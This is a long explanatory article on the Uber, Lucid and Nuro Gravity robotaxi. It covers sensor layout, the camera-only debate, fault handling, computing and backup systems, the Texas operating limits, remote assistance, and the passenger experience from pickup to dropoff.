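A spinning lidar scans all the way around from one point, which makes its measurements easy to combine. But in the middle of a roof, it has to be mounted high enough that the roof doesn't block its view of the ground nearby. On the Gravity, a lidar 70 cm from the roof edge would need to be about 50 cm above the roof to see the ground 3 metres away. This is one reason many older robotaxis have a sensor tower on the roof.

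Solid-state units are small enough to fit around the rim, but each looks in only one general direction, so the car needs several. If each unit covers 120 degrees (again an assumed figure), three just complete the circle, and four overlap by 30 degrees at each join. If one failed, the lidar would have a gap in its view but would still cover the other directions. Each added unit also brings another window to clean, more cabling and another sensor that must be aimed exactly.

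Solid-state lidars are also less prone to wear. A lidar that spins ten times a second turns 432,000 times in a 12-hour day, and its motor and bearings must withstand this for years on a vibrating roof. Awan reported that Nuro expected fewer moving parts to improve reliability and make manufacture easier, and that its new units covered the sides and rear better. Some solid-state designs still steer the laser with a tiny moving mirror. The case for using solid-state lidar in a low halo on thousands of cars is strong if the units have enough range, but Nuro has not published that figure.

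### The case for cameras alone

For nearly two decades, developers broadly agreed that a safe automated vehicle needed several kinds of sensor, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Tesla broke with this view in 2016, adopting the idea that cameras with enough computing power would eventually be sufficient.

Cost is a large part of Tesla's argument for using only cameras. Cameras are "dirt cheap compared to lidar", Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. A company can therefore put them in every car it sells and train its software on the video they collect. Supporters also point out that people drive mainly by sight, so pictures must contain most of the information a driver needs. Using only cameras also avoids conflicts in which radar indicates an obstacle but the cameras don't.

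Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has given the main reply. He argued in a talk that a system with "weak sensing" reaches a safety ceiling long before it becomes much better than a human driver (Electrek, *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*, 2026). Waymo's 220 million driverless miles give his view some support, though the company has invested heavily in lidar and has reason to defend it. Nuro has made the narrower claim that its delivery vehicle's mix of sensors makes detection reliable at night and in rain.

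The value of a second type of sensor depends on how often it fails at the same time as the first. As an invented example, suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million. Now suppose heavy rain falls during 1% of driving and raises each sensor's miss rate to 1 in 20. Even if their misses within the rain are unrelated, the combined rate rises to about 26 in a million, and 25 of those 26 happen in the rain. A lidar therefore adds less safety than simply multiplying the miss rates suggests, and radar is worth adding because rain affects it less. The higher risk of both sensors failing in rain also helps explain why Nuro's Texas plan does not allow the car to drive itself in heavy rain.

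The cost argument is weaker for a taxi than for a private car. If the extra sensors cost $10,000 and last five years, they add less than 4 cents a mile to a robotaxi that covers 180 miles a day, 300 days a year, and about 17 cents a mile to a private car that covers 12,000 miles a year. The data argument also applies poorly to these partners. Weinberger's example was a company that sells 500,000 cars. Lucid doubled its quarterly output in the last three months of 2025 to 8,412 cars, a rate of about 34,000 a year.

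Nuro needs a car that can safely carry passengers in early 2027. Because it has a small fleet and little room for error, paying for lidar and radar is the safer choice. Tesla may yet show that cameras alone are enough, in which case cheaper cars would put pressure on Uber's fares.

### Dirt, glare, rain and knocks

Different faults leave different traces in a sensor's data, and software can use these to recognise them.

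| Problem | How it shows itself | What can compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on a camera | A blurred patch that stays still while the scene moves | Overlapping cameras, lidar and radar |
| Glare | A white area that shifts as the car turns | Lidar, radar and cameras that face another way |
| Rain | Distorted camera images, and false lidar reflections close to the car | Radar |
| Misalignment | One object appears in two places when sensors are compared | Recalibration |
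| Damage | A lost signal, a fixed crack in the image or a sudden change of angle | Overlapping sensors until repair |

Obvious faults are often the easiest to handle. If a camera goes dead, the computer detects the loss at once. A thin film of road salt is harder because the picture loses contrast gradually, and distant pedestrians fade while the camera still appears to work. Software can look for this by checking whether the camera recognises objects as far away as it normally does, or whether it keeps missing objects that the lidar finds.

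According to NVIDIA's *Ready to Roll*, the next-generation Nuro Driver will include systems that remove dirt from sensors. Nuro has not said whether these systems use water, air or wipers, and the partners have not confirmed that the Gravity has them. Waymo builds cleaning systems into its sixth-generation hardware and relies on lidar and radar when something limits a camera's view.

Washing the sensors could add to a depot's work. If ten sensors each used 20 millilitres of fluid every ten minutes on a dirty day, a robotaxi would use 14.4 litres in a 12-hour shift. It would need a large tank or a refill during the day, unless it used bursts of air to clear lighter dirt.

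Misalignment is the hardest fault to spot because each sensor can produce a clean picture while the combined picture is wrong. An error of 1 degree misplaces an object 100 metres away by 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane, which could make an oncoming car appear to be in the robotaxi's lane. An error of 0.1 degrees shifts the object by only 17 cm.

Calibration means finding exactly where each sensor is and which way it points, so that software can combine the sensors' measurements correctly. In a factory or workshop, engineers usually do this by placing the car in front of targets at known positions. The partners have not published their procedure for the Gravity.

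On the road, a car can calibrate its sensors against the objects around it. If the lidar repeatedly places the edges of lamp posts and buildings slightly to the left of where the camera sees them, one of the two sensors has probably turned. Software can then calculate the correction, but it cannot restore a view blocked by a bent panel. Nuro is developing mapping software that combines live sensor data with stored map information and can calibrate sensors in real time, but it has not described the steps or how large an error the software can correct.

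Sensors in a stiff halo should keep nearly the same positions relative to one another even if the whole module shifts, while those in the fenders and spoiler can move separately. On many SUVs, the rear spoiler is part of the tailgate. If that is true of the robotaxi, any sensor in the spoiler moves whenever the tailgate opens, and it would have to return to within a fraction of a degree of its original angle when the tailgate closes.

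Fenders also get scraped. A light knock in a car park may only spoil the paint on a consumer Gravity, but on the robotaxi it could misalign a sensor or crack its window. The fleet's mechanics would then have to check the sensor's alignment as well as the panel before the car returned to service.

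## Computing, backup systems and stopping safely

When someone steps into the road, the robotaxi's computers have well under a second to process sensor measurements and start braking. They also have to keep control of the vehicle if a battery, a brake part or one of the computers fails.

### From a pedestrian's first step to the brakes

Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans 25 metres ahead. The pedestrian is 2 metres to the side of the robotaxi's path and walks towards that path at 1.4 metres per second. A self-driving system typically responds in five steps.

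1. The sensors pick up the pedestrian. The cameras record a human shape and the lidar measures its position.
2. The software combines the measurements. The sensors do not all take them at the same instant, and the car moves 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second. The software has to correct for that movement before it can match the shape in the camera image to the lidar's points.
3. The software predicts where the pedestrian will go. At a steady walk, they will enter the robotaxi's path in 1.4 seconds. The robotaxi would arrive after 1.9 seconds and hit them.
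4. The software plans a response. Swerving would work only if the next lane were empty, so it plans to brake in a straight line at 5 metres per second squared.
5. The computer sends the plan to the brakes and steering.

If all this takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4 metres before the brakes act and another 18 metres while braking, so it stops 3 metres short of the pedestrian. If it takes 0.6 seconds, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 7 mph. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked equally hard would reach the pedestrian at about 26 mph. The partners have not published the robotaxi's reaction time.

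In the last step, according to Lucid, Nuro's system sends Lucid's car a target rate of deceleration, and the car calculates how to achieve it. The car combines regenerative braking, in which the motors act as generators, with ordinary hydraulic brakes.

This division of work makes sense because the same brake pressure slows a full car less than an empty one. Six riders and their luggage, estimated earlier at 1,140 lb, add about 19% to the weight of an empty Grand Touring, so the same deceleration takes about 19% more force. Lucid knows its own brakes and can correct for the load, so Nuro doesn't have to model them.

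### A learned driving model with explicit checks

A single program can handle all the steps. Nuro describes its driving model as "end-to-end", which usually means that engineers train one neural network to turn sensor data into a driving decision. Lucid says in its CES press release that the system blends this model with "clear, verifiable safety logic", and Nuro mentions "reliable safeguards" on its website. Neither company lists the safety checks.

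In the pedestrian example, a check might reject any plan that does not satisfy

vt + v²/2a < d

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before braking, a is the deceleration and d is the length of clear road. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the left side is 22 metres and the right side is 25, so the plan passes. Engineers can test a rule like this at every speed the car can reach. They cannot do the same for every image a neural network might receive.

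The model is a large network, and running it takes an enormous number of multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. A check like the one above needs only a handful of operations and could run on a small, separate processor. If the model and its checks shared a chip, a single fault could stop both. NVIDIA's development kit for Thor includes a small, separate processor of this kind, called a safety microcontroller. Nuro has not said where its checks run.

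### DRIVE AGX Thor and Hyperion

Thor is a system-on-a-chip: it combines a graphics processor, general-purpose processor cores and other circuits on one piece of silicon. NVIDIA published these figures for Thor and its predecessor, Orin, when it announced the development kit.

| Specification | Thor | Orin |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | Up to 1,000 trillion | Up to 254 trillion |
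| 4-bit operations per second | Up to 2,000 trillion | Not listed |
| Processor cores | 14 | 12 |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB per second | 205 GB per second |

An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. 4-bit numbers are less precise but take half the space, so the chip spends less time fetching a network's stored values from memory before it can use them. For a network of 7 billion values (an assumed size, since Nuro has not published the size of its own), one full read takes about 26 milliseconds at 8 bits and 13 at 4 bits. Thor does nearly four times as many 8-bit operations a second as Orin, but its memory is only a third faster. Memory speed may therefore limit a large driving model more than computing speed does.

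The development kit has 64 GB of memory and is rated at 350 watts. Two such computers would use at most 8.4 kWh in a 12-hour day, which fits within the 12 kWh assumed earlier for all the sensors and computers. A production computer may use more or less than the kit.

Hyperion is Nvidia's wider platform. In *NVIDIA Expands Global DRIVE Hyperion Ecosystem*, Poorsartep describes it as a reference architecture for computing and sensors, meaning a tested design that other companies can adopt or adapt. NVIDIA's *DRIVE Hyperion* specifies two Thor chips, 14 exterior cameras, four interior cameras, nine radars, one lidar, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a set of outside microphones.

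That reference design doesn't establish which parts the robotaxi uses. The Gravity's halo alone contains several lidars, so Nuro has evidently not copied the reference sensors. The CES press release says only that the computing is "based on" Thor, which it calls part of Hyperion, and doesn't give the number of chips or computers.

The other evidence on the number of Thors is mixed. Saha (2025) reported that Lucid would put two Thor units in its midsize cars for private buyers. But when Nuro chose Thor, it described a streamlined system on a single centralised chip (Nuro, 2024). Nuro also makes its own computing modules, so it could pair one Thor with a smaller backup of a different kind. The robotaxi very likely has at least two computers that can control it, because Nuro says its vehicles can carry on safely after a single fault. It is not known whether two of them are Thors, or how much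 computing power the car has in total.

### Which systems have a backup

A driverless car has nobody to take over if its computer, power supply, steering motor or brake controller fails, so each of these needs a backup. The backup has to be switched on already, because a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres every second.

Boussaid, Lucid's finance chief, said Uber chose the Gravity partly for its "redundant architecture", InsideEVs reported. The companies have published some specific details of that architecture, but much of their description is general.

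| System | Specific detail published | General claim | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-voltage power | Two batteries | They provide redundancy | What each one supplies, and for how long |
| Steering | Duplicate sensing of angle and torque | Lucid designed in a backup from the start | Whether a second motor can turn the wheels |
| Braking | Duplicate sensing of pressure and position | Stopping stays "stable and reliable" after a component fails | How much braking force remains |
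| Computing | Thor-based main computer | A "high level of redundancy" | How many computers there are, and what the backup can do |

If two steering sensors disagree, the car can compare both with its actual rate of turn to find out which is wrong. But duplicate sensors do not provide backup steering or braking, and they cannot turn the wheels if the steering motor fails. Lucid calls its braking "fail-operational", an engineering term for a system that keeps working after a fault, but it has not published a test result or described the second braking path.

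The two low-voltage batteries are the best-documented backup. An electric car's high-voltage battery powers the motors, while a low-voltage system runs the electronics, including the airbag controller and exterior door handles. Nuro's Texas plan reproduces part of Lucid's emergency guide, which shows that the Gravity has two batteries for this system.

A backup battery can be small if it only has to power the car until it stops. Suppose the computers, steering and brakes together draw 1.5 kilowatts and the battery holds 240 watt-hours. It would last nearly ten minutes, which is more than enough for a ten-second stop using about 4 watt-hours, but not enough to finish the car's shift.

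Washabaugh described two further backups in Lucid's consumer cars, a dual-rail power system and a ring-shaped data network. Messages can travel around the ring in either direction, so one cut cable does not isolate any computer, though two cuts would isolate everything between them. The partners have not said whether Nuro's computers connect to this ring.

A backup system also has to be tested regularly, because it could break without anyone noticing. Suppose the main steering and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 20,000 robotaxis, each driving 12 hours a day, the main steering would fail about 880 times a year. If each car tested its backup every 12 hours of driving, the fleet would have a steering failure with no working backup about once in 19 years. If each car tested it once a year, the fleet would have about 19 such failures a year.

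Frequent tests do not help against a weakness that both systems share, such as a software bug or a connector that feeds them both. This is a reason to prefer a backup computer of a different design, although two designs cost more to develop and maintain than one.

Nvidia says Thor supports uses up to ASIL-D, the strictest grade of the car industry's electronic safety standard. That grade describes what the chip is suitable for, and a car that contains the chip does not automatically receive it. Nuro says its validation "draws from" that standard and from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which is weaker than claiming certification.

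### From a single fault to a safe stop

If one low-voltage battery fails, the other should keep the essential electronics running. Nuro says its vehicles can continue operating safely after a single fault of this kind. But the robotaxi would then have no backup for the remaining battery, and a second failure could be much more serious. Nuro's Texas plan does not specify whether the car would finish its trip or how soon it must go for repair. It would be reasonable for the car to finish a short trip and then go straight to a depot, but less reasonable for it to finish an hour's drive first.

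A failure of the main computer at 45 mph would be more serious. Another computer would have to detect the failure, perhaps because a regular signal had stopped arriving, and then take over the steering and brakes. According to the Texas plan, after a "significant fault" the vehicle turns on its hazard lights and comes to a safe stop. Engineers call this stopped state the minimal risk condition.

Stopping gently from 45 mph, at 2 metres per second squared, takes ten seconds and about 100 metres. The road may bend in that distance, so the backup must be able to steer as well as brake. One solution is for the main computer to send the backup an updated escape path several times a second, so that it always has a recent one to follow. Nuro has not said whether its system works this way.

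The Texas plan also does not specify where the car stops. Pulling over protects the riders from traffic behind, but it requires working side sensors and an empty space. Without those sensors, stopping in its lane may be safer than crossing another lane. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available in the circumstances, which may still be considerable on a fast road.

### Nuro's operating limits in Texas

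Even without a fault, the car must stop when it leaves its operational design domain, the conditions in which Nuro designed it to drive itself. Nuro's April 2026 plan sets these limits for the Gravity in Texas, where it operates in the Houston area.

| Condition | Without a driver | With a safety operator |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 70 mph |
| Roads | Surface streets with a speed limit of 45 mph or less | Highways with a speed limit of 70 mph or less |
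| Time of day | Day or night | Day or night |
| Permitted weather | Light rain, light to moderate fog | Light rain, light to moderate fog |
| Excluded weather | Snow, ice, heavy rain, heavy fog | Snow, ice, heavy rain, heavy fog |

The plan does not explain the lower speed limit for driverless cars, but there are good reasons for it. A car has 2.4 times as much kinetic energy at 70 mph as at 45 mph, and other drivers do not expect to find a car stopped in a highway lane. The drawback is slower travel, since 15 miles takes 15 minutes on a freeway at 60 mph and 36 minutes on streets at an average of 25 mph.

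If snow, ice, heavy rain or heavy fog arrives during a trip, the car stops until conditions improve or a remote operator takes control. Because bad weather can affect every car in a district at once, a fleet operator would need to watch the forecast and call cars in early. Otherwise, many cars would need somewhere to stop at the same time with riders on board.

These limits apply to Texas. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Kothari and Faisal, 2026) names the four Bay Area cities where driverless tests began in November but gives no speed or weather limits. The future Bay Area service may have wider or narrower limits than the Texas plan.

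### Police stops and crashes

According to Nuro, a driverless Gravity should stop when it detects a police car's lights and siren. It then switches off its motors, locks its brakes so it cannot roll and turns on its hazard lights to show that it is no longer driving itself. In its plan, Nuro tells officers they may approach from either side but should avoid standing directly in front of or behind the car.

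Because the car has no driver, a remote specialist at Nuro answers an officer's questions. The specialist can confirm whether the car is in autonomous mode and send its documents electronically, and the car also carries paper copies. The car does not start driving itself again until an officer tells the specialist that it may, so it will not leave merely because the police car's lights have gone off.

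After a crash, the Gravity does not drive itself. The remote specialist calls the emergency services if necessary, a Nuro employee comes to the scene and the company has the car towed. A stopped car can block the road, but a damaged one may have misaligned sensors, and pulling over could drag a person trapped underneath. The plan does not describe how the car detects a crash. A hard impact is easy to detect from the sudden change in speed, but a slow brush against a bicycle might barely register.

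### What remote staff can do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Nuro replied on 3 March that its remote assistants "do not directly drive vehicles". They give limited advice when the car encounters something unusual or ambiguous, and the Nuro Driver can override unsafe advice. If the car loses its connection completely, it brings itself to a safe state.

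The Texas plan, dated a month later, seems to allow more. It says that if the police request it, a remote specialist may be able to manoeuvre a stopped car "via teleoperation", which normally means driving it remotely. The two documents may be compatible, because the letter calls the Nuro Driver the only driver while the vehicle is in driverless mode, and a police stop ends that mode. The plan may also be loosely worded, since it lists engine oil among the fluids that could leak from the Gravity, which is electric.

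If remote staff can drive the car, their commands can reach its steering and brakes, so the connection needs strong security and the car needs a low speed limit during remote driving. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Nuro has not published an equivalent limit.

Remote staff could not have saved the pedestrian who stepped out between the vans. Nuro's one-way delay is 200 milliseconds, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. With that delay in each direction and one second for the remote assistant to react, the car would have travelled 19 of the 25 metres before the command arrived. Remote help is better suited to a car that has already stopped, for example at a junction where a builder is waving traffic through a red light.

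All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this, citing a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The Uber, Lucid and Nuro robotaxi uses different software, but the case shows that a car can follow dangerous advice if it does not recognise the danger.

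None of the seven would disclose how often remote staff step in. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how many remote staff a fleet of 20,000 Gravitys would need, or how often a weak mobile signal would leave a car waiting at the roadside.

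## Finding the car, boarding and riding

Suppose a customer, Maya Patel, books a Gravity robotaxi outside a busy hotel. She is travelling with her husband, two teenagers, a four-year-old and her mother, who walks with a stick. Each of them has a suitcase. A taxi driver would wave to them, load the bags, help Maya's mother into a seat and tell the teenagers to fasten their seat belts.

Most of what is known about riding in the robotaxi comes from the companies and from reporters who saw the car at CES. According to Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* (2026), selected Uber employees began hailing the cars through the app in April, with a safety operator on board, and gave the partners feedback. The partners have not published this feedback. GeekRadar noted in November that the start of driverless tests came with no data on riders' experience either.

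Uber also has not explained how the public will book a car for six. According to Uber's *The future just pulled up*, a guide to autonomous rides in vehicles of all makes, customers cannot request an autonomous car directly, but they can state a preference for one and then order an ordinary category such as UberX or Uber Comfort. Uber doesn't offer autonomous cars through UberXL, its category for larger groups, and currently limits each autonomous car to three riders. Under those rules, Maya's family would need two cars. Uber will have to change the rules before it can sell the Gravity's six seats.

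### The halo's lights and messages

People usually find a ride-hailing car by its number plate, its model and its driver, who may flash the headlights, wave or ask for the rider's name. On the robotaxi, the halo partly replaces these cues. Hawkins reported that its displays can show "Hello" and the rider's initials. Lucid says the lights give status updates from pickup to dropoff, and Gizmodo reported that they come in different colours.

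The partners have not published the list of messages or the meaning of the colours. At pickup, the most useful message would be whether the car will stay where it is or move along the kerb, which a driver would normally signal by hand. At dropoff, a warning that a door may open would help cyclists behind the car. They could see a coloured band of light but probably could not read any words, because the displays are reportedly on the front and sides.

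The letters also have to be large enough to read from a distance. Heise's *Uber tests Lucid robotaxis in San Francisco* describes the display as small. A person with normal sight can just read a letter that takes up one-twelfth of a degree of their view from top to bottom. If the letters are 7 cm high (an assumed figure), Maya could read them from at most 48 metres away, which is enough for a hotel forecourt but not for a stadium car park. The distance would be rather shorter in rain or low sun.

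Hawkins compared the displays to Beacon, an earlier Uber light that drivers fixed to the windscreen and that glowed in a colour the rider picked in the app. A colour is easier to recognise from far away than a letter, but people can reliably tell only a few colours apart. If 20 riders each picked one of eight colours at random, each rider would have a 92% chance of seeing their colour on at least one other car.

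Waymo (2022) described Car ID, which shows two letters on the roof of its Jaguar cars while they wait. The rider chooses the letters and their colour. Waymo's cars also work through Uber's app in Austin, Texas, where they show the rider's initials on the roof dome, according to Uber. The Gravity's initials therefore follow a method Uber's customers already use.

Waymo offers more help than this to people who cannot see the car. Its app gives walking directions through sound and vibration as well as on the screen. Waymo's *Accessibility features* explains that riders can also make the car play a chime or honk its horn. Waymo added the chime because riders were reluctant to use the horn, which drew attention to them and could annoy bystanders. It chose high-pitched piano runs and bells, which people could pick out from farther away.

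Uber's app has a horn button for autonomous cars, but the partners have not said whether the Gravity can play a distinctive sound. A blind rider cannot use the halo's lights, so sound and walking directions matter more to them than a better display.

### How often two cars show the same initials

There are 26 × 26 = 676 possible pairs of letters. Suppose 20 robotaxis are waiting outside the hotel and each shows a pair drawn evenly from the 676. The second car differs from the first with probability 675/676, the third differs from both with probability 674/676, and so on. The chance that all 20 differ is

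(675/676) × (674/676) × … × (657/676) ≈ 0.75

so at least two of the cars match about 25% of the time.

Maya's own risk is much smaller, because she is affected only if one of the other 19 cars also shows MP. That probability is

1 − (675/676)¹⁹ ≈ 0.028

or about 3%. The first figure is higher because 20 cars form 190 different pairs of cars, and a match between any of them counts. With five waiting cars instead of 20, Maya's risk would be only 0.6%.

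Real initials are less evenly spread, since far more names begin with J or M than with Q or X. If two random riders shared initials once in 250 times rather than once in 676, Maya's risk would rise to about 7%, and the chance that at least two cars in the row show the same initials would rise to roughly half. A rider whose initials are shared by 1% of customers would find them on another car 17% of the time.

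Letting riders also choose from eight colours would raise the number of combinations from 676 to 5,408 and, if riders chose evenly, cut Maya's 3% to about 0.4%. Uber could also let riders change their letters, for people who don't want their initials on a car in the street. But two letters, even in colour, can't identify a car with certainty, so the robotaxi needs another check.

### The plate, the lock and the name on the screen

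Uber tells riders who book any autonomous car to check its number plate, make and model against those in the app. If several Gravitys are lined up, riders can tell them apart by the plate. The rider then presses "Unlock car" in the app.

The lock is a stronger check than the initials because it does not depend on Maya's attention. If the app sends its command only to the car Uber assigned her, another car showing MP stays locked. She could still get into that car if its own rider had just opened it. The touchscreen in the back would then be one more check. A photograph from Lucid shows the greeting "Hey Anderson" and a button labelled "START RIDE", and Carscoops reported that the screen also gives the destination. Seeing someone else's name and destination should stop Maya from pressing the button.

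Uber wrote these unlocking instructions for autonomous cars in general, and the partners have not confirmed them for the Gravity. They very probably apply, since nobody inside the car can open the door. Their weak point is that they depend on the customer's phone. If its battery has died, a driver can ask for the customer's name and let them in, but a locked robotaxi would need a remote employee to confirm who was outside.

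Uber gives customers seven minutes to board an autonomous car, which is plenty for a commuter with a laptop bag but tight for six people who have to load suitcases and strap in a child seat. In *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*, Uber promises that a Waymo car will wait if a rider has reached it and needs more time to settle in. Uber's general guide does not include this promise, which riders in a six-seat robotaxi also need.

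### Six riders and six suitcases

If the six seats are the consumer Gravity's seven minus the driver's, which is an inference, there is one in front, three in the middle and two at the back. Riders must then be able to use the front passenger seat, because the other two rows hold only five people.

Uber's current rules don't settle how many people may ride in the robotaxi or whether any of them may sit in front. Its general guide allows three riders, all in the back. The United Arab Emirates version of Uber's *The future just pulled up* allows three to five, depending on the vehicle, also all in the back. But in Waymo's cars, Uber's customers may use any seat except the driver's. Lucid and Nuro also write of "configurations" for up to six, which could mean that some robotaxis will have fewer seats or that riders can fold some of them.

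The four-year-old must sit in the back, as Uber requires for any child who needs a car seat or booster. Uber does not supply child seats in its autonomous cars, so Maya must bring one and fit it herself. The front seat would probably suit her mother best, since it is the easiest to reach with a walking stick.

The teenagers would take the third row. In most three-row SUVs, people reach it by sliding or tilting part of the second row forward, so the teenagers would have to board first and get out last. If Maya straps the child seat to the part that moves, she blocks their way. A driver used to carrying families would point this out. The app could suggest a seating order while the group waits, but Uber has not announced such a feature.

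With all six seats in use, the main luggage area is only the space behind the third row. Six large suitcases, each 75 by 50 by 30 cm, take up 675 litres, not counting the gaps between them. Six cabin bags, each 55 by 40 by 23 cm, take up about 300 litres. Folding the third row would make more room but leave four seats.

Lucid calls the luggage space generous, but the partners have not published its volume with six riders aboard. Uber should state how many cases fit as well as how many people, because a family that finds out at the kerb that its luggage doesn't fit has to order a second car. Weight may also be a problem, since six riders and their cases would use up most of the consumer Gravity's load limit.

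Riders can open the tailgate with a button on the second-row screen, according to Carscoops. This is convenient at the end of the ride, but at pickup Maya wants to load the bags before she gets in. Uber's app has a trunk button for its autonomous cars, which would let her do that if it works with the Gravity. Uber asks riders to close the trunk by hand.

### Screens and controls

Riders have at least two screens: the wide display across the dashboard and the touchscreen for the second row. No published description mentions a screen for the third row.

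| Function | What the companies have shown or described | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the ride | A button on the rear screen, below the greeting | Whether it works with a door open or a belt unfastened |
| Heated seats | Adjustment on the screens | Which seats have heating |
| Climate | Adjustment on the screens | Whether each row has its own temperature |
| Music | Selection on the screens | Which services, and whether riders can use their own accounts |
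| Progress | A map and an estimated dropoff time | Whether people in the third row can see them |
| Support | A way to contact staff | How quickly staff answer |
| Pulling over | A request on the screens | How long the car takes to stop |

One person can easily run all of this, but six people may want different music and temperatures, and those in the third row would have to ask someone else to press the button. Waymo's newest robotaxi, the Ojai, has three screens, and what each one shows depends on which seats people occupy (Waymo, 2026). A rider alone in the car who sits in the right rear seat sees the full controls there.

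Uber could achieve much of this by also putting the controls in its app. Waymo's customers can set the temperature, legroom and music on their phones before the car arrives, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. An app still gives control mainly to the person who booked, so Maya's teenagers would need a shared link or have to ask a parent to change the settings.

### How the display explains a stop

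On the way to the airport, the robotaxi stops at a green light before turning right because people are on the crossing. Maya's husband, in the second row, cannot see why it has stopped. A taxi driver might nod towards the people or mutter about them.

The robotaxi's display shows objects that the Nuro Driver has detected and the path it plans to take. In an image released by Lucid, the car's route appears on a top-down map with the words "Waiting for pedestrians". If the planned turn runs across a crossing with people on it, a rider can work out why the car has stopped even when another passenger's head blocks the view. Lucid says the display also shows when the car is slowing for traffic lights, changing lanes or dropping someone off.

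The display is probably most useful when the car stays still for a while, because a rider with no explanation may think it has broken down. It helps less with sudden braking, which Lucid acknowledges may come without warning to riders. A change in the planned path on the display might give an attentive rider a second or two to prepare for a routine stop, but nobody can read a message in time during an emergency. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* tells customers to expect more sudden braking than they are used to.

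The display can look normal until the car does something wrong, even if the system has misunderstood the street. The software can draw only what it has detected, so if it misses a pedestrian, the screen shows an empty road there. The display also looks normal when the system detects a cyclist correctly but wrongly predicts that they will go straight on.

The written explanation may also be inaccurate, because Nuro's driving model is a neural network that may not produce a reason for each decision. Nuro has not explained how the display gets its messages. Separate software might detect that the car has stopped near pedestrians and choose the most likely caption, which would usually be right but would still be a guess about why the car stopped.

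Riders can compare the screen with the view through the window, but this is a weak test. Suppose Maya counts 300 pedestrians during the ride and finds all of them on the screen. If the system missed 1% of pedestrians at random, she would still have a 5% chance of seeing no mistakes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Her perfect count therefore barely rules out a 1% miss rate, which would be dreadful for a car that passes thousands of people a week. A pedestrian missing from the screen doesn't prove that the system failed either, since designers may leave out distant people to keep the picture simple.

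### Asking the car to pull over

Riders can ask the robotaxi to pull over at any time, Electrek reported. Gizmodo called this an "emergency stop setting", but Lucid uses the word "request", which suggests that the car first looks for a suitable place. Waymo's cars respond to such a request by finding a safe spot, unless the rider cancels, and a support worker may call to check that everything is all right.

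At 25 mph, a car that needs 30 seconds to find a safe place to stop travels another 335 metres. That delay is reasonable for someone who has changed their mind about the destination, uncomfortable for a sick child and too long for riders who smell smoke. Nuro has not said whether the Gravity treats these cases differently. A second, clearly marked option for emergencies would be worth having even if people sometimes pressed it by mistake, because a missed emergency could kill someone, while an unnecessary stop usually delays the trip by only a few minutes.

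The button's location matters for the same reason. Waymo puts it on the screen and in the app. If the Gravity had it only on the two known screens, the teenagers in the third row could not reach it. A physical button in each row would also work for a guest who doesn't have the app and for anyone who cannot see a touchscreen.

Passengers getting out into traffic, such as a group of six at an airport, may open a door in front of a cyclist. Human drivers often check their mirrors and warn passengers about a passing bicycle. A cyclist at 15 mph covers 20 metres in three seconds, so one who seemed far away can reach the door as it opens. The robotaxi's side sensors could detect the cyclist, and the car could then sound a warning or briefly hold the door shut. The partners have not announced either feature, but according to The Next Web, they used the employee rides to test pickups and dropoffs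 in particular.

### Doors, seat belts, lost property and dirt

If a passenger leaves a door ajar, a robotaxi can detect it but, with no driver to close it, may have to wait for someone to come and shut it. If each of 20,000 robotaxis made 20 trips a day and one trip in 1,000 ended this way, the fleet would need help 400 times a day. This is one disadvantage of adapting a private car, whose owner would have good reason to shut the doors. Lucid has not said whether the Gravity robotaxi can close its own doors.

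Seat belts are harder to check than doors, particularly in the third row. The car could stay parked until everyone had fastened their belt, but it would need to distinguish an unbelted teenager from a heavy rucksack. Belt and seat sensors can partly do this, and a cabin camera or a remote employee could settle doubtful cases. The partners have published no rule for what happens if someone unbuckles during the ride. The car could pull over, though this may be too strict when a parent unbuckles briefly to reach a child.

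Uber already has a lost-property procedure for robotaxis. Techyes (2026) reported that customers flag the item in the app and give the details to a support agent in the United States. If staff find it, a courier returns it for $15, or the customer can collect it from the depot. This should work well for a suitcase, but it is less certain to work for a phone that slips between the rear seats, because several other groups may use the car before anyone cleans it.

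Drivers also wipe up spills and air the car between rides. Lucid has made the Gravity's fittings tougher, but mud and smells would still need cleaning. A camera can show a coffee stain, though perhaps not one on the third-row floor, but it cannot detect the smell left by cigarette smoke. If one trip in 500 needed a clean that took the car out of service for an hour, the same fleet would lose 800 vehicle-hours a day, equivalent to 67 taxis on 12-hour shifts. The companies have not published a cleaning schedule or said how a rider could refuse a dirty car and get another quickly.

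### Riders who need more help

The partners have not described any way for passengers to ride in their wheelchairs. The robotaxi shown at CES was an SUV with ordinary doors, and neither Lucid nor Nuro mentions a ramp or a place to secure a wheelchair. Someone who can move from a wheelchair to a car seat could ride, but would have to bring a helper to fold the chair and lift it into the back. The service is therefore not equivalent to a ride with a driver who provides that help.

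Waymo has not solved this problem either. Its customers can ask for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, but people drive those vehicles and help passengers board and secure their chairs. Its Ojai should be easier for people who can walk a little, like Maya's mother. Waymo (2026) describes a low step, a flat floor and doors that open like a lift's. Giving the Gravity such a floor would probably require Lucid to redesign the body, which the partners set out to avoid.

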